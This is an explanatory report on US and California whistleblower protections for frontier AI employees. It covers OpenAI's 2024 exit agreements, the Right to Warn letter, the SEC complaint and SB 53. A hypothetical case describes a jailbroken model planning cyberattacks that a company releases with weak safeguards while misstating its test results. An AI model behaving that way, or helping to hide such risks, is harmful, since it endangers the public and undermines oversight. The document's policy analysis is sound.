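# Whistleblower protections for AI company employees as a source of government warning about frontier AI risks

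## What do whistleblower laws protect, and where did AI employees stand?

A whistleblower is usually an employee who reports an employer's misconduct, and whistleblower laws forbid the employer to punish the person for it. The United States has dozens of these laws, but Congress and the state legislatures wrote nearly all of them with other industries in mind. They left patchy and uncertain protection for employees of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. California filled part of this gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would also address it by adding federal protection.

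Governments have a practical reason to care about whistleblower protections, because the people who test a new model, generally before release, may be the only ones who know what it can do. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that often only a model's creators will have both the information and the expertise to spot its risks. A government could also learn about risks by requiring tests before release, outside audits, registration of models or reports of accidents, but in mid-2025 the United States had made hardly any of these mandatory. Even securities regulators, who have far stronger powers to demand information, pay insiders for tips.

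In AI, insiders are current and former employees, contractors, and outside evaluators with access to a company's systems. Officials in Washington have trouble finding out what these people know. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, attribute this to the speed of progress, the opacity of the models, the shortage of technical staff in government agencies, and distrust between Capitol Hill and Silicon Valley. They write for groups that campaign for AI safety laws or support whistleblowers, and they want Congress to pass the bill. Officials face the same problem in technology policy generally. Bloch-Wehba (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Tech Whistleblowing*, credits insiders' disclosures with prompting congressional hearings and new bills on subjects from cybersecurity to free speech.

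Of course, an insider can be wrong, or can have a grudge. Whistleblower laws deal with this by attaching conditions to the protection.

### The parts of a whistleblower law

A protected disclosure is a report that meets a whistleblower law's conditions. Retaliation is dismissing, demoting, threatening or otherwise punishing someone for making one. Employers in the United States normally have wide freedom to decide whom to keep on. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes whistleblower protection as a small interference with freedom of contract, justified by the public's interest in enforcing its laws. How far a law interferes depends on who makes the report, what it is about, who receives it, what grounds the person has for it, and what a court or agency can do for them afterwards.

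Nearly all of these laws protect employees, and many define the term broadly. According to OSHA's *Retaliation Protection by Subject*, a list kept by the federal workplace-safety agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Act also covers former employees and job applicants. The federal antitrust whistleblower law covers contractors, subcontractors and agents. Such coverage matters for AI because outside firms do some of the testing, which is why LawAI recommends protecting contractors and independent auditors. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Best Practice Whistleblower Law Standards*, which advises congressional offices on drafting, goes further and recommends protecting anyone who comes forward, including volunteers and shareholders.

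The laws vary more in what a person may report. Some protect only reports that the employer broke the law, while others also protect warnings about a danger, even if nobody broke a law. The best-known danger standard is in the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most federal civil servants and nobody in private industry. It protects reports of illegality, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or gross waste, as well as warnings about any "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the tribunal for federal employees considers the likelihood and timing of the harm when deciding whether a danger is specific, and the consequences when deciding whether it is substantial. A policy disagreement alone doesn't qualify. Under this test, a log of a model breaking into a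 replica of a hospital network would probably fare much better than a general fear that models are getting too capable.

Protection also depends on whom the employee tells. Most private-sector statutes protect reports to a manager or the government, but not to the public. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law on corporate fraud, for example, protects reports to a federal regulator or law enforcement agency, to Congress, or to someone at the company with authority over the employee or power to investigate. The law for federal civil servants protects disclosures even to journalists, unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure or an executive order makes the information secret. In one case cited by the Congressional Research Service, a federal court held that this law covered disclosures a former chief of the U.S. Park Police had made to the *Washington Post*.

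Most whistleblower laws require the employee to have a reasonable belief, not to be right. For federal employees, the test is whether a disinterested observer with the facts the employee knew or could easily have found out could reasonably reach the same conclusion. The employee does not need proof and may report a violation that has not happened yet, provided it is "real and immediate". A bad motive does not cancel the protection. Many private-sector statutes also use the phrase "reasonably believes". This standard suits AI testing well, because an evaluator often has strong evidence that a model is dangerous but cannot be certain.

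An employee who proves retaliation can typically get the job back, lost pay and legal costs, but a good claim can fail on the details of the law. The House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* gives filing deadlines that range from 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act to three years under the Whistleblower Protection Act. It also describes a law for intelligence staff that bans retaliation but gives them no way to seek relief. The burden of proof differs too. Under the model the office recommends, the employee has to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

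### Rewards and reporting duties

A ban on retaliation limits what an employer may do after an employee reports a concern. It does not require employees to report or add any incentive beyond conscience.

Reward programmes give employees a financial incentive to report. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million. The Internal Revenue Service generally pays 15 to 30 percent in large tax cases. GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, shows that rewards and protection don't necessarily come from the same agency. The SEC can penalise a company for retaliating, but it cannot reverse a firing. OSHA can order reinstatement under some of its statutes but pays no awards. The Federal Trade Commission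 (FTC), which handles fraud and deceptive business practices, takes tips from the public but can offer neither rewards nor protection.

The SEC and the IRS fund their whistleblower awards from the money the government recovers from wrongdoers. An AI scheme copied from theirs would pay nothing for a warning about a danger that breaks no law, because the government would recover no money.

Laws can also require the company itself to report, as SB 53 does for certain safety incidents, but this works only if the company complies. The duty still helps whistleblowers indirectly. If a company hides an accident it is required to report, it violates the law, and even the narrower whistleblower statutes protect an employee who reveals that violation.

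### The federal patchwork

Federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers through separate statutes for particular industries and subjects, not through one general statute. Congress passed many of them as it turned its attention to one sector or another. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes*, updated in January 2026, reproduces them, and OSHA enforces the anti-retaliation parts of more than 20. The table gives a sample from OSHA's list, with the aviation entry from Wilson and colleagues.

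| Law | Whose employees | Reports it protects | Days to file a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Private businesses generally | Workplace safety and health | 30 |
| AIR21 | Aviation companies | Air safety | 90 |
| Energy Reorganization Act | Nuclear licensees and their contractors | Violations of nuclear energy law | 180 |
| Food Safety Modernization Act | Food makers, packers, shippers and importers | Violations of federal food law | 180 |
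| MAP-21 | Carmakers, part suppliers and dealers | Vehicle defects and safety violations | 180 |
| Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act | Companies generally | Criminal antitrust violations | 180 |

An engineer at a carmaker who reports a defect to the Department of Transportation can rely on a whistleblower statute written for that situation, but an engineer at an AI company has no equivalent. According to the House Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, the tech industry has no dedicated whistleblower statute, so its workers must rely on general laws such as the Occupational Safety and Health Act and Sarbanes-Oxley where those apply.

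These laws seldom fit frontier AI risks. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to AI companies, but it concerns hazards to people at work. A model that could help an attacker shut down a power grid is a danger to the public rather than a workplace hazard. Sarbanes-Oxley covers companies with registered securities or a duty to file reports with the SEC, along with certain subsidiaries and contractors. In 2025 many AI developers had no publicly traded shares. The law also protects only reports about mail, wire, bank and securities fraud, breaches of SEC rules, and fraud against shareholders. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report violations of securities law to the SEC.

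Employees have tried to fit safety concerns into this framework by arguing that a company that breaks its public safety promises has misled its investors, which is securities fraud. OpenAI employees made a version of this argument to the SEC in 2024. Wilson and colleagues point out that it fails when a company made no such promises, because the company hasn't misrepresented anything, however dangerous its model. Perversely, employees of the least forthcoming company would then have the least protection.

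Employees who go to the FTC are no better protected, even though the agency handles misleading claims about products. FTC officials told GAO that none of the statutes OSHA enforces specifically protects the people who typically bring information to the FTC.

### California's general statute and court-made law

The main whistleblower law for most frontier AI employees was a state one, section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code. It protects public and private employees in every industry in California, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters.

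The law's text, as published by FindLaw, gives employees several strong protections. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for taking information to any government or law enforcement body, to a superior, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Nor may it retaliate because it suspects that the employee has reported something or may do so. The protection applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job, as it is for safety testers. Employees may also refuse to take part in illegal activity. An employer that breaks the rules owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, on top of other remedies, and a court can make it pay the employee's legal fees.

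But the section has three gaps for someone worried about an AI model. Most seriously, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, so danger alone isn't enough. Second, the section protects employees, and an independent contractor or outside evaluator is generally not one. Third, under subdivision (g), the section does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. A company that fires a tester for passing on unreleased results has an obvious argument that it was enforcing confidentiality, not punishing a report.

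Where no statute applies, an employee can turn to the common law, which is law made by judges. Employers in most of the country can fire people for any reason or none, but courts in 44 states recognise an exception for firings that offend public policy. It is unclear how much this exception helps AI employees. LawAI thinks that whistleblowing often qualifies when it serves public safety or law enforcement. Wilson and colleagues are more pessimistic because courts have required the whistleblower to identify a specific statutory violation, which raises the same problem as section 1102.5. Both agree that coverage varies by state. Even with a lawyer, an employee often can't predict how a particular court will rule. In its narrowest form, the doctrine forbids only firing, so it may not cover a demotion or a quiet removal from projects.

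### Trade secrets and contracts

Keeping the job is only half of the employee's problem. The company might also sue.

A trade secret is information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are the obvious example. It is less clear whether safety results qualify. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a finding of serious risk may not be a trade secret even if the testing method behind it is one, but relying on that would be risky for an employee. Wrongfully disclosing a trade secret can lead to a civil suit or, in some circumstances, prosecution. The main criminal provision in the U.S. Code (2023) carries up to ten years in prison, but it requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. A tester who writes to a safety agency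 has no such intent, so a civil suit is the more realistic threat.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives whistleblowers immunity. It protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an attorney or, directly or indirectly, to a federal, state or local official, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers court filings under seal. Unlike California's section 1102.5, it extends to contractors and consultants. Employers have to mention the immunity in their confidentiality contracts. An employer that leaves it out cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees from an employee who never got the notice.

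The phrase "suspected violation of law" excludes reports about dangers that are legal. The immunity protects employees from liability under trade secret law but does not ban retaliation, so an employee who reports may still lose their job. It also does not excuse obtaining files by unlawful means.

There are good reasons to limit which disclosures the law protects. LawAI notes that if the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's weights by hiring someone who had access to them, and a public account of a dangerous capability might help others reproduce it. Requiring disclosures to be confidential addresses both problems. It is harder to see why the employee should also have to suspect a violation of the law, since an official can keep a report of a lawful danger as secret as a report of a crime.

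Contracts are the other obstacle. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids an employee to share a company's confidential information, and a nondisparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but employees who speak up still risk a lawsuit, and specialists told GAO that broad NDAs deter people even when no court would uphold them. FTC officials described witnesses who declined to cooperate because of an NDA, and others who would talk only after notifying the company under investigation. Some statutes, including Sarbanes-Oxley, provide that no agreement can waive the employee's rights. Section 1102.5 prohibits any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents reporting, but LawAI read the same words in an early draft of SB 53 as probably not covering an NDA negotiated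 with one individual. These agreements were mainly a concern for lawyers until 2024, when the exit agreements that OpenAI put to departing staff became public and made them a political issue.

### A test that finds a dangerous model

Bullock and Arnold offer a hypothetical case that shows how these rules work together. An AI company trains a model that beats its competitors on many benchmarks. A routine internal safety test shows that, with some jailbreaking (prompting that gets around a model's safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks. The evaluators think these attacks could cripple critical infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure to keep up with other developers, the company adds safeguards that its own employees consider easy to circumvent, releases the model, and misstates the test results in public. An employee who knows the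 real results confidentially reports them to an appropriate government agency, and the company fires the employee.

Under 2025 law, no industry-specific federal statute would have helped the employee. If the company had publicly traded shares, the employee might have argued under Sarbanes-Oxley that the false statements defrauded shareholders. An employee of a private company usually could not have made even that argument.

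In California, the employee would have had to say which law the company broke, and releasing a dangerous model was not clearly illegal. Bullock and Arnold concede that after a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might find a charge that leads to a conviction, because some American criminal laws are very broad. But they call the illegality "highly uncertain" and doubt that the employee would have any recourse.

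This may be a little too pessimistic. Section 1102.5 requires only reasonable cause to believe that there was a violation, and false public statements about a product's safety look a lot like fraud or a deceptive business practice. The employee could make a case, but it would be about the false statements. If the company had released the same model with the same weak safeguards and said nothing about the tests, the danger to the public would be the same, but the employee would not have their best legal argument.

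Trade secret rules further weaken the employee's position. The company could say that it fired the employee for disclosing confidential test data, and cite subdivision (g). The federal immunity might block a trade secret suit, but only if the report was solely about a suspected violation, and it would not restore the employee's job. The employee may well have signed an NDA too.

The employee has to work all this out beforehand, perhaps while paying a lawyer. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee knew of no government channel for whistleblowers and believed that using one would have breached the confidentiality agreements they had signed. One response can't show how common this is, but the belief was understandable given the state of the law. A railway worker who reports a hazardous safety condition, or a civil servant who reports a substantial and specific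 danger to the public, doesn't need to name a broken law.

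## What did the 2024 nondisclosure disputes reveal?

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking shares they had already earned. Few outsiders knew about this, because anyone who signed the exit papers also promised to keep the terms secret. Less than a week after a reporter publicly described the papers, OpenAI apologised and dropped most of the restrictions. An open letter from AI employees, a complaint to the SEC and questions from Congress followed over the summer.

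### The exit papers

OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a general release, a contract in which they gave up legal claims against the company. Such releases are common, but OpenAI's also contained a nondisparagement clause and a nondisclosure agreement that covered the contract itself. *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post that Adam Scholl co-wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, reproduces key clauses. Employees promised not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. This promise had no end date, and employees had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". Anyone who broke these promises would be liable for all the resulting damage to OpenAI.

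The contract was hard to refuse because employees who didn't sign could lose their vested equity. Equity vests once an employee has stayed long enough to earn it, and people at technology companies generally think of vested equity as already theirs. A company that wants a departing employee's signature usually pays something extra for it, but OpenAI offered only what the employee already had. Its separation letter gave people with vested units (its term for the shares) 60 days to sign the release if they wanted to keep the units.

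A Vox story of 22 May, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, described how the company pressured employees to sign. In two cases the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review them, a company representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed under this pressure.

One former employee refused to sign and looked for a lawyer, and OpenAI sent him new papers with a different threat. If he didn't sign, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales a private company arranges so that its staff can sell shares for cash. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, so he might have been left with valuable shares he could not sell.

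Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". A lawyer who drafts employment agreements was more forgiving, telling the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that people who receive equity should expect a nondisparagement clause, and that anyone who signs without legal advice has only themselves to blame (Mowshowitz, 2024, *OpenAI Fallout*). But even this lawyer objected to the seven-day deadline and to turning a release of claims into a secret lifelong ban on criticism.

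The leverage has probably grown since. OpenAI's stock-based pay later averaged about $1.5 million per employee, according to company data reported by TechSpot.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, focusing on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI asked him to sign the exit papers, but he refused because he and his wife had decided that his freedom to criticise the company later mattered more than the equity.

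The size of Kokotajlo's sacrifice came out almost by accident, when a LessWrong user, simeon_c, suggested in *simeon_c's Shortform* that donors should compensate him and asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo answered that it was probably at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, cites press estimates of $1.7 million to $2 million in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Kokotajlo didn't yet know what he would want to say with the freedom he had kept. He was also still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so he could criticise OpenAI but could not reveal what he had seen there.

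Kokotajlo was probably not the first employee to leave OpenAI without signing the agreement, although Mowshowitz wrote that everyone before him had signed. Scholl's post lists three other former employees who either hadn't signed it or had never received it, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired that spring, says he turned down equity rather than sign. But the public learned of the terms because Kokotajlo talked openly about refusing to sign and other people leaked the documents reporters needed. A regulator who had asked former employees whether they were free to talk might have learned nothing, since those who had signed could not admit that the agreement existed.

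Piper (2024) reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* on 17 May that she had seen the agreement. After the story appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

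Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. Kokotajlo got his equity back. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI would also remove the nondisparagement language from the papers and release former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

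### What OpenAI's leaders knew

Altman admitted that OpenAI's exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but wrote that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees in a message leaked to Vox that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. He took the blame for the delay.

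The documents make it hard to fully accept that Altman did not know about the equity clauses. He had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Under those documents, former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's holdings to zero, and it alone decided who could sell in a tender offer. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the NDA. Vox asked how the clauses had been included without Altman's knowledge and got no direct answer.

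Altman's account could be true, because a chief executive might well sign a stack of incorporation papers without studying the clauses on former employees. Kwon's is harder to believe, because the condition was in a letter to employees that he had signed. The timing also counts against OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes that the company claimed to have spotted the problem in February, yet Lightcap's name was on exit papers with the old terms as late as 29 April.

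Some former staff drew the harsher conclusion. Twelve of them submitted a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and one, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to employees about what he knew (Fortune, 2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but his view was not unusual among people who had left.

### Silence without a lawsuit

OpenAI says it never took anyone's vested equity, but the threat of losing it was enough to keep people quiet. Scholl estimates in a post that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements since 2017, based on a list of former staff rather than a count of contracts. Even a much smaller number would be a lot of people to silence for so long.

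The secrecy clause remained in force after the apology. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email releasing him from the nondisparagement clause and wanted to announce it, but noticed that he was still forbidden to reveal that the clause had existed. He spoke only after asking for and getting the company's permission, and other people may have said nothing.

It was difficult to tell how many former employees OpenAI had released from their promises not to criticise it. When Scholl's post appeared, only five people had publicly confirmed their release. The post proposed that former employees who were free to talk should say so, which would make the silence of the others more conspicuous. The worry was that some former employees now worked on AI policy or tested models for safety, where a secret promise not to criticise OpenAI would be a serious conflict of interest.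 Piper replied in the comments that she was confident OpenAI had released people widely. About half a dozen former employees she was already in touch with had all told her they were released, and she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and been left out, except where the agreement was mutual. By her account, the exceptions included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI. Their opinions of OpenAI's safety work would have been more informative than most.

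The wording of the emails left doubts too. Some told recipients that OpenAI was "releasing" them from the agreement, but others said only that it "does not intend to enforce" it, which left OpenAI free to change its mind. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and went on to run METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, pointed out that her contract could change only in a document signed by both sides, which an email from the company was not. The emails also didn't settle who could sell shares. OpenAI said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that it didn't expect this to change. *OpenAI #8* (2024), another of Mowshowitz's posts, quotes CNBC reporting that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million of shares, while current employees could sell $10 million.

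Barnes had signed the nondisparagement clause but assumed that it did not cover reasonable or factual criticism, and she could not recall ever holding back for fear of a financial penalty. Lawyers later told her that the agreement was probably unenforceable. In her experience, researchers mostly held back for other reasons. Ordinary confidentiality agreements already barred any criticism based on what they had seen inside a company. AI companies could also punish critics informally, for instance by losing interest in joint research or making life harder for a critic's former colleagues. And many researchers wanted to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners.

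For a government that wants early warning, Barnes's point about confidentiality matters more than the lifelong nondisparagement clause. A former employee without such a clause can publicly call a company reckless, but an official needs to know which test failed and what the model did. Ordinary NDAs cover that kind of information, and OpenAI's concessions in May 2024 did not change those NDAs.

### The Right to Warn letter

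On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies addressed this problem in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter to the leading AI companies. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Ziegler. The other two were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

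They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell governments. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower protections would not help much, the signatories wrote, because those "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four things:

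1. Make and enforce no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and do not retaliate for such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former employees can also raise concerns with the public, provided they protect trade secrets.
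4. Do not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that employees should use an anonymous internal and regulatory channel first, once a good one existed. Until then, they wanted to remain free to go to the public.

OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also pointed to an anonymous hotline the company had opened for employees that spring and to its new Safety and Security Committee.

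Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, argued against the letter in more detail. He accepted that whistleblower protections have to exist in some form. But he said that confidential information from a frontier company can be dangerous in itself, and that the letter would let safety staff disclose it at their own discretion. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if the researchers might later expose what they heard, so the people best placed to notice a problem would know less. Achiam added that staff had always been free to talk publicly about the dangers of AI in general, as long as they kept confidential information to themselves.

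Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed with the prediction about meetings. She wrote that colleagues had asked for her view of ethical problems before launches, knowing that it might delay the product, because they trusted her to be reasonable. That may depend a lot on the company. Saunders, one of the signatories, tried to narrow the dispute. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, he separates trade secrets, which could help someone copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or safety measures that give no competitive advantage.

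Achiam is right about model weights, training methods and working instructions for misuse, because an employee who posted them online could cause the harm they were warning about. His argument is much weaker against a private report to an official. It doesn't support the exit papers at all, because a company can protect trade secrets without banning criticism for life or threatening vested equity.

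The letter came with few specific allegations, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* remarked, though many readers had expected the signatories to reveal something terrible. Nanda said that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and had signed as a matter of principle. The most concrete claim came from Kokotajlo, who told the *New York Times* that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without waiting for approval from a joint safety board. Microsoft at first denied this but later confirmed it. In July, the *Washington Post* reported complaints that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

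If these accounts are accurate, they show poor discipline about safety, which a regulator would want to know about. They don't show that OpenAI was hiding a catastrophic danger, and no one has produced evidence that it was. The signatories still had confidentiality obligations, so their silence on details proves little either way. But anyone who cites 2024 as a case of insiders revealing a concealed threat is claiming too much, because the insiders mostly revealed the contracts.

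### The complaint to the SEC

On 1 July 2024, a lawyer for "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, about a formal complaint against OpenAI. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) made the letter public on 13 July. The letter concerned OpenAI's employment and nondisclosure agreements as well as its severance agreements. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) reports that the agreements allegedly required employees to get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and barred them from accepting whistleblower awards. The whistleblowers asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024).

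The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, adopted by the SEC in 2011, which bars anyone from impeding a person's direct communication with the SEC about a possible securities law violation. The rule specifically mentions "enforcing, or threatening to enforce" a confidentiality agreement to impede such communication, so a company can violate the rule without going to court. The rule therefore suits a case like OpenAI's, where the alleged harm came from what people believed they had signed.

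The rule applies to any "person", which includes private companies as well as those listed on a stock exchange. In September 2023 the SEC used it to fine Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. The whistleblowers accused OpenAI of much the same thing.

But Rule 21F-17 protects only communications with the SEC about securities law. It would not cover a tester who finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon and wants to tell a security agency. The federal trade secret immunity has a similar gap. Even if the tester could present the danger as securities fraud, the report would go to the SEC, which has no particular expertise in biological weapons.

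AIWI's case study, which covers events into 2026, reports that nobody has disclosed any SEC action on the complaint. The SEC usually keeps investigations confidential, so it may have investigated the agreements and closed the matter, or it may never have opened an investigation. Either way, no official has ruled on whether OpenAI's agreements were legal.

### Questions from Congress

Five senators used the complaint to press OpenAI for answers in a 22 July letter to Altman, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024). Among other things, they asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research. They also asked for confirmation that the company had removed any contract terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns. They requested replies by 13 August.

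On 1 August, Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa with a long record on whistleblowing, sent Altman a letter. He asked what OpenAI had changed in its NDAs, how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether the SEC was investigating. Any such requests would cast doubt on a company's claim that it does not restrict these reports. A week later, two Massachusetts Democrats, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, also sent a letter. According to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024), they wanted details of the company's whistleblower protections to judge whether "federal intervention may be necessary".

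OpenAI responded publicly that it had already fixed the problem. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) quoted its spokespeople as saying that the company had removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process, and that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with government agencies. The policy was not public at the time. When OpenAI published it in October 2024, it recognised a right to report to agencies such as the SEC, but AIWI's preliminary review found that its promises against retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding. If the company broke those promises, an employee might therefore have no claim in court.

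### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's standard severance agreements also contained nondisparagement clauses, which people on LessWrong began to discuss in July 2024. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied there that the company had been removing the clauses since 1 June, that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them. Because they could talk about the agreement, Anthropic's former staff avoided the bind that Schlatter had been in. Still, the company explained itself publicly only after outsiders had raised the subject, although it had presented itself from the start as the more safety-minded competitor.

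One current and one former Google DeepMind researcher signed the June letter, but Google declined to comment on it. Google's agreements never received the scrutiny that OpenAI's did, perhaps because nobody leaked them.

By January 2026, the companies differed widely in what they promised. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades them on whether they state that NDAs and nondisparagement agreements cannot block whistleblowing about safety. AIWI reports that Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7 each, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba zero. A zero means that the company had disclosed no such protection, which does not show that it was silencing people.

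A company can withdraw all of these promises. AIWI quotes a *Lawfare* article's observation that OpenAI's concessions did not change the law, so any frontier AI company could still propose equally broad terms to its staff. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change this by preventing employees from signing away their right to report.

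## What does California's SB 53 protect?

SB 53 protects some employees of frontier AI companies who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger, even when the company has broken no law. Other employees must still report a violation to be protected, as they did under section 1102.5. There are now more violations they can report, because SB 53 also imposed new safety and reporting duties on the companies. Contractors and outside evaluators gained no protection. The whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, and the companies' duties are in the Business and Professions Code.

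### Who can report what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Several of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

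SB 53 covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A frontier developer may not prevent a covered employee from reporting, or retaliate against them for reporting, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act's transparency rules. The report can go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The act doesn't protect reports to the press or the public, even in an emergency.

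All other employees keep their existing rights under section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly leaves intact. An accountant or a product engineer can therefore report a breach of SB 53's transparency rules to any government agency, because the breach violates a law. Their protection is weaker than a covered employee's, even when both report the same breach. Section 1102.5 has an exception for employees who violate trade secret confidentiality, and section 1107.1 has none. SB 53's ban on contracts that silence staff also applies only to covered employees.

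It is unclear how many people SB 53 covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives a wide reading and a narrow one. On the wide reading, anyone with some responsibility for information security might qualify, because one kind of critical safety incident is a theft of model weights that leads to a loss of property. On the narrow reading, only the safety team qualifies, or only those members of it who deal with catastrophic risks. The institute thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide.

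It is less clear whether the act covers an engineer who trains models and comes across a dangerous capability. An engineer who isn't covered could tell a colleague who is, and the colleague could report it. But the act doesn't protect the engineer for telling the colleague unless the information also shows a violation of some law.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

The definition of a catastrophic risk sets both an amount of harm and a list of causes. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the company's work with a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of that harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

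- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
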